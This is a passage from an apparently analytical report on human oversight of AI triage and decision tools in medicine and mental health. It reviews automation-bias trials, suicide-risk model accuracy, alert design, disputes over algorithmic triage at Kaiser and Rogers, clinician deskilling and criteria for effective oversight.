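However, clinicians do sometimes change their first view. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor describing symptoms of a possible heart problem, and asked four questions about triage, risk and treatment. On the triage question, only 12% correctly chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

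The doctors could revise each answer with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. They read a prepared GPT-4 response for the first two questions and consulted the model freely for the other two. Average scores over the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who had seen a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who had seen a Black woman. Much of the improvement was on triage. Many doctors had therefore accepted advice that contradicted their first answers, and this would have made patients like this one safer.

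The same study shows how false confirmation could arise. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test within two or three days. Most of the doctors had made that mistake before they saw any advice, so the software might have confirmed the same mistake in a later group.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

The AI Act relies on training and awareness to keep overseers alert. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had more of both than most hospital staff are likely to get. This is the Pakistani trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*. It was planned for 50 doctors, and 44 took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the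 answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult the usual medical sources as well as ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half of the doctors got unaltered suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with errors in three cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers, giving points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

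Doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received partly wrong suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with partly wrong ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

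These averages understate the harm from wrong suggestions, because half of the second group's cases came with good advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the cases with good advice, their leading diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. Doctors who never looked at a wrong suggestion couldn't be misled by it, so the effect on those who did look was probably even larger.

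The trial has no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. But it does show that doctors were still vulnerable to serious errors after a substantial course that included critical evaluation. A provider or hospital that relies on a short training module and an on-screen warning has little reason to expect better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial, in which 72 trained doctors tested an additional safeguard.

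Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, which goes too far. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from missing the benefit of good advice. That benefit can be large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar Pakistani trial of 58 doctors trained to use language models, in which those with access to one scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, even doctors who received partly wrong suggestions did better than they would have done with none. The comparison is rough because the trials tested different groups of doctors, but it is a reason not to conclude that an imperfect tool is worse than no tool.

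In that second trial, the language model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so training had not stopped doctors from overlooking or rejecting good advice either. A course that only taught them to be more suspicious might have widened this gap.

### From one wrong answer in three to four in five

Three experiments outside mental health show more clearly how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Participants accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each of 21 short cases, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

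They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones. They should have learned from the feedback that this adviser was wrong more often than not, yet they kept accepting much of what it recommended. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but as Choudhury and colleagues point out, lower trust in bad advice doesn't mean that people will reject it. A hospital that surveys staff about their trust in a tool therefore learns little about whether they catch its mistakes.

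*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

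The lowest of the three rates comes from an experiment that used errors the tool made itself, not ones the researchers planted. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the tool's answer and could change their own. The tool searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. On the questions that three physicians rated, it was wrong about one time in eight.

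Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse with the tool. When the tool was wrong, physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the tool was right, physicians who had been wrong failed to take the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The two rates were similar, but because the tool was usually right, the physicians, like the prescribers in the antidepressant experiment, had many more opportunities to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

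When physicians thought at least one citation supported the tool's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who had already changed their minds may have judged the sources more kindly. Even so, the result fits the effect of explanations in the antidepressant experiment. Visible reasons make advice more persuasive, and people find it hard to tell whether the reasons are good.

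### What makes clinicians follow or resist

Expertise gives clinicians only limited protection against wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread most of the mammograms shown with those suggestions. Maslej and colleagues found little sign that experience affected how psychiatrists rated wrong advice, although only eight of their participants had 11 to 20 years of practice. In Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment, participants with more self-declared expertise were more sceptical of advice that disagreed with their own judgement. This scepticism protects patients only if the expert's judgement is better than the tool's, and self-declared expertise is weak evidence that it is.

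Familiarity with AI has no consistent effect on how much clinicians rely on it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar did so 5% of the time. The more familiar clinicians also made less accurate choices and felt more confident about them, perhaps because they ignored recommendations that were right two times in three. The difference therefore doesn't show that knowledge of AI protects against over-reliance. Among Kim and colleagues' 420 physicians, by contrast, those with prior exposure to AI were more likely to say that the tool had contributed to their decision.

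A service can't choose good overseers by asking who knows about AI, partly because people rate their own familiarity. In the antidepressant experiment, 96 of 220 clinicians called themselves very or extremely familiar with machine learning, while only four of the psychiatrists in Maslej and colleagues' sample rated themselves above the middle of a similar scale.

Clinicians' general attitudes to AI may have little effect on whether they follow wrong advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of what they thought of AI or how reliable they believed the system to be. They also judged the drug to be more effective for those patients. Clinicians who act on a wrong classification can therefore come to see evidence that it was right, so experience on the job might not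 correct the error.

Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted recommendations less in cases they considered harder to diagnose, although clinicians might be expected to rely on the tool more when they are less sure of themselves. But participants rated difficulty after reading the recommendation, and a strange recommendation could make an easy case look hard. Lyell and Coiera's review suggested that the difficulty of checking the advice may matter more than the difficulty of the case.

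The software's stated confidence probably also influences whether clinicians follow its advice, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest this as a topic for future research. In their experiment, the top recommendation always came with reassuring numbers, including a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months. Wrong recommendations had the same range of scores as right ones, so clinicians who took these numbers as a sign of quality could not tell the two apart.

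It also matters whether clinicians judge the case before they see the advice. The dermatology physicians did, and they kept their right answers in about two-thirds of the cases where the tool was wrong. The nurses and physicians who saw the case and the recommendation together accepted half of the wrong advice, but the tasks and people differed too much for a fair comparison. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested the timing of advice more directly, by asking people whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. In triage, that could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough under-triage.

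### From written cases to a triage desk

A written case contains everything the researchers thought relevant, and the clinician can't ask the patient anything. A crisis counsellor who doubts a "routine" rating can ask the person another question and perhaps find out that the rating was wrong. The experiments may therefore exaggerate over-reliance. They may also exaggerate it because participants who rush through the cases to get a gift card harm no one. But they may understate it because participants know their decisions are being studied and have no ringing phone or queue of other patients to deal with.

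The high rate of planted errors is another reason for caution. Between 30% and 52% of the advice was wrong in the radiology, antidepressant and nursing experiments and for the second group of trained doctors. No service would knowingly keep a triage tool that was wrong so often, and clinicians may check less when their tool is usually right. Physicians in the dermatology experiment followed wrong advice less often even though errors were rarer, but they had to answer each question before seeing the advice.

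The software is also dated. Jacobs and colleagues used a simulated system in 2019, Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 from 2023, and the trained doctors in Pakistan used GPT-4o. Current models make fewer mistakes, but these experiments don't show whether clinicians will catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining ones, which may be subtler and better argued.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but because the comparison measures general changes in how doctors write and decide, it could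 easily miss a few patients for whom a doctor accepted a dangerous error.

The most important figure for mental-health triage is still missing. No one has yet measured how often crisis-service clinicians who read a message from someone in danger leave it at the tool's rating when that rating is too low. Bashkirova and Krpan compared advice that agreed with clinicians to advice that didn't, which doesn't show how often clinicians accept a rating that is too low. Goh and colleagues studied triage, but they used a single chest-pain case and planted no errors.

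Suppose 1,000 people in an emergency contact a service, and its tool under-triages 55 of them (5.5%, the chatbots' rate in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study). If clinicians accept its wrong ratings as often as the dermatology physicians gave up their right answers, about 19 of the 55 stay at the lower level of urgency. At the nurses and physicians' rate in the pilot study, about 28 do. Both figures use rates from other fields and assume that a clinician reads all 55 messages.

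## Why a reviewer misses the patients an AI tool ranks low

In a busy service, staff may not read all 55 of those messages in time. The clinicians in the experiments saw every case, so they had a chance to correct each piece of wrong advice. But a triage tool also determines which cases a person looks at, and when. If it wrongly rates someone as urgent, a clinician soon talks to them and can notice the mistake. The most dangerous error is wrongly rating someone as routine, because that person waits at the bottom of a queue or gets a link to a self-help page, and the overseer sees no sign of the mistake on her screen.

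### Ten emergencies among 8,920 people

Suppose 10,000 people message a crisis service and 100 of them are in an emergency. An AI tool flags some of the messages for immediate attention. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90% of the emergencies. Its specificity is also 90%, so it leaves 90% of the other messages unflagged.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
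| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people are emergencies, so the tool's positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8%. That seems low for a tool that is right about 90% of each group. But there are 99 other contacts for every emergency, so even a 10% error rate among them produces most of the flags. If *p* is the share of all contacts that are emergencies, then:

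PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The tool is still useful. A flagged person is about 74 times as likely to be an emergency as an unflagged one, so a nurse with limited time is right to start with the flagged messages. But ten emergencies remain among the 8,920 unflagged people, whom she has no particular reason to look at.

A quick check of the unflagged messages would probably not find them. If she reads 100 at random, the chance that at least one is a missed emergency is:

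1 − (1 − 100/8,920)^10 ≈ 0.11

About eight times out of nine, she would find no emergencies and might conclude that the tool is safe. She would probably reach the same conclusion about a tool that missed 30 emergencies instead of ten, because she would still find none in 100 messages about 71% of the time. She would have to read about 600 messages to have an even chance of seeing at least one of the original ten, and she would still have to recognise it as an emergency.

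### False alarms above the cut-off, missed emergencies below it

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. The flagged messages in the example could easily cause it, because the nurse opens 12 for each emergency she finds. At any point in the list, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the next 20 messages contain no emergency. If each message takes ten minutes, she and her colleagues spend 180 hours on the flagged group, or two hours per emergency. Dismissing a flag without much thought would be right 11 times out of 12, so the habit is easy to acquire. If they came to dismiss even 10% of the real emergencies this way, they would miss nine more people, almost as many as the tool itself missed.

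Among the unflagged, the typical mistake is an omission error. The nurse's skill can't help these people unless she sees their messages, as a small extension of the earlier formula for final accuracy makes clear:

share of emergencies caught = sensitivity × r + (1 − sensitivity) × v × u

Here *r* is the share of flagged emergencies that the nurse recognises, *v* is the share of unflagged emergencies whose messages she reads in time, and *u* is the share of those that she recognises. If she never looks below the cut-off, *v* is zero, and the service can't catch more than 90% of emergencies, however alert, well trained or sceptical she is. Reading 100 unflagged messages at random raises *v* to only about 1%. If *r* is 90% and *u* is 100%, the service then catches 81.1% of emergencies, compared with 81% if she reads no unflagged messages.

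A service also learns much more about false alarms than about missed emergencies. It can calculate the PPV from its own files, because staff talk to everyone the tool flags, but it can't calculate the sensitivity unless somebody finds out what happened to the patients the tool didn't flag. They may have gone to a hospital elsewhere, recovered or died without the service hearing about it. Staff will rightly complain about the 990 false alarms, and the obvious response is to raise the cut-off. That reduces the complaints but increases the number of missed emergencies, and the service's own records may show only the drop in false alarms.

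### How well suicide-risk models do

Published models that predict suicide and self-harm have the same problem with rare events. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The pooled PPVs ranged from 6% to 17%, depending on the outcome and the study design, so the invented tool's 8% is realistic. The pooled specificities were between 91% and 95%, but the sensitivities were between 45% and 82%, so the tool's sensitivity may be higher than is realistic. In their summary, Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms rate as low risk more than half of the people who later die by suicide or go to hospital after harming themselves, which corresponds to the lowest pooled sensitivity, 45%.

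*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* reports worse figures for suicide alone. In a subsample of cohort studies, about 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide were likely to be false positives, and the models might predict fewer than half of all suicides.

Other reviews report much higher PPVs. In *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, the average PPV was 41% across the 46 studies that reported one, with a range from 2% to 100%. Those models would not necessarily do better in a clinic. Spittal and colleagues point out that many researchers test models on samples in which half of the people have harmed themselves or died by suicide. In such a sample, the invented tool would have a PPV of 90% with the same sensitivity and specificity. The review with the 41% average also included models that predict suicidal thoughts, which are far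 more common than suicides.

Spittal and colleagues calculated how one hypothetical model would perform in different groups over one year. They assumed that a high rating was ten times as common among people who go on to have the outcome as among those who don't. The model's PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people who had left hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group. A hospital that buys a risk tool therefore needs the PPV for its own patients and for the outcome it wants to prevent.

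Overall accuracy is even less informative. The three models in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* correctly classified 95% to 96% of the young people in the study, but they detected only 30% to 34% of those who had attempted suicide. The rate of attempts, calculated from the published figures, was about 2.7%, so a model that flagged nobody would have classified about 97% correctly.

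Changing the cut-off moves errors from one group to the other. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* (Barak-Corren and colleagues, 2023) reports how one model performed at five cut-offs among 7,560 American patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour:

| Specificity | Patients flagged | Detected, of 52 | Missed, of 52 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 76 | 1 | 51 | 1.3% |
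| 95% | 387 | 12 | 40 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 770 | 19 | 33 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1,535 | 33 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 48% | 3,961 | 47 | 5 | 1.2% |

To detect 47 of the 52 patients, the model had to flag more than half of everyone it assessed. Raising the specificity from 90% to 95% halved false alarms, from 751 to 375, but the model missed seven more patients. A manager trying to reduce alarm fatigue might make this change without knowing about the additional misses.

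These models use past records to forecast an event that may be months away, while a crisis-line triage tool reads what someone is writing now. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study recognised about 94% of emergencies, but the messages they were given contained every relevant fact. A person counted as a "false positive" in a suicide study may still be very unwell and benefit from a phone call.

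Spittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models are too inaccurate either to find people at risk or to decide who gets priority. They recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should have their needs assessed and receive effective aftercare. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, are more optimistic about their own model. They tested it on 77,973 patients in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* and thought the number of people staff would have to screen was reasonable, since the calculation required no extra data or interviews. Much of this disagreement depends on how a model is used. If a flag only prompts an additional conversation, a mistake wastes some time, but a patient wrongly rated "low risk" may get less care and die as a result.

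### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that don't

The Vanderbilt team later ran a randomised trial to test whether clinicians act on the model's warnings (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). The trial took place in the medical center's neurology clinics, which didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, carry an increased risk. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window that interrupted their work or a silent notice of an "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel of patient information. Moving the cursor over the notice opened the same window.

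Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the silent notice (4%). This is strong evidence against relying on a risk score that a clinician has to notice. In 96% of visits with the silent notice, clinicians didn't act on the information through the alert, even though a provider could say the notice gave them all they needed to oversee the patient's care.

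The pop-up worked much better, but clinicians still decided against an assessment in 58% of visits. They chose to do one in 121 visits but recorded it in the notes in only 63. That is 22% of all visits with a pop-up, compared with 8% among similar patients in the same clinics a year earlier. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have clicked the button and then not asked. Either way, counting clicks would have overstated the number of documented assessments.

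Some clinicians may have been right to ignore the alert. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the estimates were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. The researchers found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in that period in either group. The medical center's records could miss an attempt treated at another hospital, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. In a 2021 study, the team had already warned that the model didn't work equally well everywhere and needed recalibration before use in a new setting.

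The trial can't show how quickly alert fatigue would set in, because its 71 clinicians received only about four pop-ups each over six months, far fewer than a crisis nurse might see in an hour. Walsh and colleagues name alert fatigue as the main disadvantage of interrupting people. They also cite research in which clinicians preferred silent alerts but admitted they might not notice them.

The trial also can't show how many patients the model missed, because the researchers didn't follow up the patients from the 7,136 visits without an alert. They see limiting potential screening to 8% of visits as an advantage. That is reasonable in these clinics, where staff had rarely screened anyone before and the alerts added to the checks. A patient without an alert would be worse off only if the clinician took its absence as reassurance. But limiting screening to 8% of visits would be alarming in a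 service that had previously screened everyone.

Triage without AI can also stop too early. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes the usual process in three large American health systems, where staff typically start with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. If a patient denies thoughts of death or self-harm, or doesn't complete the form, the process may end there, although the clinician can continue. The planned trial will test whether a risk model can help staff find patients this process misses. Even an imperfect model may be much better for these patients than having no second source of warnings.

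### What Limbic's own studies measured

The published research on Limbic Access, the intake chatbot that many English therapy services use, is favourable, though much of it comes from the company's own staff. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 NHS services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that didn't. Referrals rose by 15% in the first group and 6% in the second, with larger increases among people from ethnic minorities. This benefit is relevant to missed patients too, because triage can't help people who never get in touch.

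Another study with Limbic staff among its authors, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), linked the chatbot to shorter assessments and waits, fewer dropouts, better allocation to treatment and higher recovery rates. The study was observational, and people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who prefer the telephone. Recovery rates also cover only people who started treatment, so they leave out anyone the service sent elsewhere.

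In the more recent survey of clinicians in nine services, Mircea and colleagues found that the chatbot's reports helped most when clinicians had heavy workloads. These clinicians probably also have the least time to check a report. None of the three studies set out to count people in danger whom the chatbot didn't flag. The findings are good evidence that Limbic saves time and brings more people into care, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many urgent cases the chatbot would miss.

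### What staff at Kaiser and Rogers say

Staff at two American organisations describe much worse experiences. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026), an article for the non-profit outlet Capital & Main, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, including therapists, academics and advocates. The clinicians were current or former staff of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, or Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based addiction and mental-health provider.

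Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician at Kaiser, said her team had shrunk from nine people to three in just over three years while automated tools took over some of the work. She also reported delays of weeks and cases where the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in Kaiser's chronic-pain programme, said some patients she referred for psychiatric care never received a call, or ended up in group classes when they needed more intensive help. She solved the problem by phoning a human colleague.

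Rogers announced a partnership with Limbic in late 2024. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist there, described a patient at very severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed but was admitted to the least intensive programme in her building. She estimated that at least one person in a typical group of eight or more was wrongly placed. Kate Zolandz, a former therapist at Rogers, also saw more wrong placements after Rogers began using Limbic, and an apparent lack of screening for past aggression.

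Both employers deny that software makes these decisions. Kaiser's spokesperson told Romeo that licensed clinicians assess patients and make triage and treatment decisions. Rogers gave a similar answer about admission and placement, and said it used the tool to gather information. Limbic didn't respond to requests for comment, but in a case study of Rogers it had advertised "real-time routing and prioritization based on AI-generated clinical intelligence". Both descriptions could be true if a clinician approves a placement after the software has suggested it, but then the clinician's name on the decision doesn't show how much of the judgement was hers.

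The most detailed evidence about Kaiser comes from a complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) sent to state and federal regulators in July. The complaint concerns an online "e-visit" for people in Northern California who think they have anxiety or depression. The tool asks up to 15 multiple-choice questions, seven from the GAD-7 and eight from the PHQ-9, and omits the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Instead, the opening page tells people with such thoughts to call their clinic, and those in an emergency to call 911 or go to a hospital.

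The union included four completed questionnaires. A person with minimal symptoms saw only the first four questions, then received links to stress support, self-care apps and classes. People with mild or moderate symptoms were offered virtual therapy. A person who gave the most severe answer to every question could book virtual therapy or therapy with Kaiser, but the tool didn't show how soon the appointment would be. All the recommendations appeared within seconds, although Kaiser stated on its website that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and replies within four hours.

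Four questionnaires show one way the tool could overlook someone, but they can't establish how often it sends people to the wrong place. A suicidal person who clicks past the opening page answers no question about suicide, so a clinician may not learn of it until an appointment. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist and union negotiator, told CalMatters that she typically sees patients about two weeks after triage and that their symptoms have become more serious by then (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026).

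Kaiser replied that the e-visit doesn't use AI to diagnose people or make clinical decisions. Kaiser may be right about the technology. If the tool only adds up scores and applies fixed cut-offs, it might not count as an AI system under the EU's definition either, in which case the AI Act's oversight rules wouldn't apply, though the patient's problem would be the same. California's health-plan regulator was investigating the complaint in July.

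The union also objects to Kaiser's telephone triage. It says clinicians used to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a first call, while clerical staff now follow a script that usually takes less than three. People whose answers suggest they might harm themselves or others go to a clinician. Kaiser told KQED that clerical staff are trained to pass emergencies to clinical staff, and that patients can reach a person by calling a number on every e-visit screen (*‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*). Those arrangements help people who say they are in danger, but as many as half of patients deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt, so a clinician needs some other reason to assess them.

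All of these accounts come from one side of a labour dispute. The union represents about 2,400 Kaiser mental-health workers in Northern California, who had been without a contract since September 2025, and its demands include limits on AI. It also supports two California bills on AI in healthcare and helps fund Capital & Main, as the outlet discloses. Workers at Rogers voted to join the same union in April 2026. In October, the union announced in *Federal Labor Board rejects Rogers Behavioral Health’s objection to recent union vote* (2026) that a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board had certified the vote at one clinic and issued a complaint accusing Rogers of illegally firing six pro-union workers there. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors has taken the workers' side to some extent. It adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to restrict AI in mental-health care, according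 to Gokhale (2026) in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*. Kaiser had declined to attend the board's hearing, so the supervisors heard mostly from its critics.

The larger weakness is that nobody has compared the new systems with anything. Staff remember the patients who arrived in the wrong place, but they don't meet those who did well with an app, and no one has published error rates from before the change. Kaiser was in trouble with regulators over slow mental-health care long before the e-visit existed, and cutting a triage team by two-thirds would cause delays with or without software. Quinlan estimates one misplaced patient in a group of eight or more, but a therapist might well object to one placement in eight if a colleague had made them all, since two clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study disagreed about a case's urgency 37% of the time.

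The accounts are still worth taking seriously because they describe errors that a service's own figures are likely to miss. Someone later in the process noticed the wrong decisions, sometimes weeks afterward. Kaiser and Rogers could settle much of the argument by publishing how often clinicians change a placement at the first appointment, and how often they did so in the years before the tools were introduced.

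### Do clinicians lose the skill to notice?

Finding a patient the software has overlooked takes skill, and people may lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths. The researchers measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

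In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so if the AI caused the drop, their experience didn't prevent it.

Critics doubt that it did. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is below the rate before it arrived. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain this if the AI was helping them, but a change in the patients or the workload might. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept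 their skill and paid less attention when it was off. A hospital could correct poor attention faster than lost skill, but the patients in those three months would have been no better off either way.

No comparable study of mental-health triage seems to exist. One would be harder to do, because clinicians often disagree about how urgent a psychiatric case is, whereas a laboratory can confirm an adenoma. Triage could also be more vulnerable, because a clinician who sees only flagged patients gets little practice at spotting danger in someone who seems fine, while the Polish doctors still examined every patient, with or without AI.

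New staff may never learn to triage patients themselves. According to the union's complaint, new triage clinicians at Kaiser used to watch an experienced colleague for four weeks and needed about a year to become fully competent. A service that gives this work to software could not quickly rebuild such a team. The stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions would then be much less useful, because the staff on duty might never have sorted a queue by hand.

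## What separates a real human decision from a formal one

A service can name a clinician as the decision-maker for every patient while its software makes nearly all the decisions. Neither her job title nor a log of the ratings she confirmed shows whether this is happening. To make a decision of her own, she needs the relevant facts, time to consider them, the competence to judge them, the power to change what happens to the patient, and the freedom to use that power.

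### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change the system or its effects in a way that matters for the risk;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it;
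- self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which someone exhausted, or numbed by an uneventful screen, may be unable to do;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list. They regard it as something that helps an overseer meet the other conditions, because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. The list also omits time, but they name time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, for example if the option to override disappears after a moment.

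The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But this vagueness means that if a skilled nurse with plenty of time still misses an emergency, one can always conclude afterwards that her epistemic access was insufficient. A service can use the four conditions to work out why its oversight failed, but not to establish in advance that it will work.

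### How one missing condition defeats the rest

In each of the following invented cases, the overseer lacks only one thing.

A psychiatrist has half an hour for each referral and can change any decision. The intake chatbot sends her a risk level and a summary, but not the conversation itself. One patient wrote that she had been saving up her tablets, and in the summary this became "some difficulty with medication". The psychiatrist agrees with the rating of "routine", which is right given the information she has. She needed to see the patient's own words. More skill would probably not have been enough, since the psychiatrists in Maslej and colleagues' experiment were much worse at spotting wrong summaries than wrong recommendations.

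Sterz and colleagues suggest that a filter could improve epistemic access by leaving the overseer fewer outputs to review. Their example is a tool that sets aside job applicants whom the software has obviously treated fairly. In triage, the filter would set aside patients rated as clearly routine, and the missed emergencies are among those patients. A filter would help only if it tended to make different mistakes from the triage tool.

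Suppose a nurse has to confirm 60 risk scores an hour. She can open every message, knows the tool's weaknesses and may change any score without asking. But the clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study took almost two minutes over a typical case, and at two minutes each she can read only 30 messages an hour. After an eight-hour shift, her employer can truthfully state that a qualified nurse confirmed all 480 scores, although she read only 240 of the messages. If 24 of the scores are too low, she will have read about 12 of the messages they belong to. If she recognises two-thirds of the mistakes she reads, she will have corrected about eight of the 24.

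An experienced nurse from adult psychiatry oversees triage for a teenage eating-disorder service. A 15-year-old writes that she is eating little, doing well at school and getting dizzy when she stands up, and the tool rates her as routine. A specialist would want her pulse, blood pressure and blood tests that day. The nurse reads the whole message, has time to think and could bring the girl in, but doesn't recognise the danger. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent, and a general qualification may not be enough.

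A psychologist changes a patient's rating from "routine" to "urgent". The screen accepts the change, but the booking software has already assigned the week's appointments. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" because they only seem to make a difference. Better software could fix this problem, but not if every urgent appointment were already taken. The psychologist would then only have moved the patient from one waiting list to another. A service that wants to know whether its overseers have real power should therefore count how many overrides led to earlier or different care.

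A therapist thinks a patient needs individual treatment rather than the class that the software recommends. He can accept the recommendation with one click. To override it, he must write a justification, and his manager criticises therapists with high override rates at their annual reviews. His reason for preferring individual treatment is a vague impression that the patient was hiding something, so he accepts the class. Sterz and colleagues predict that people who have to report each override may avoid one if they think they can't explain it well.

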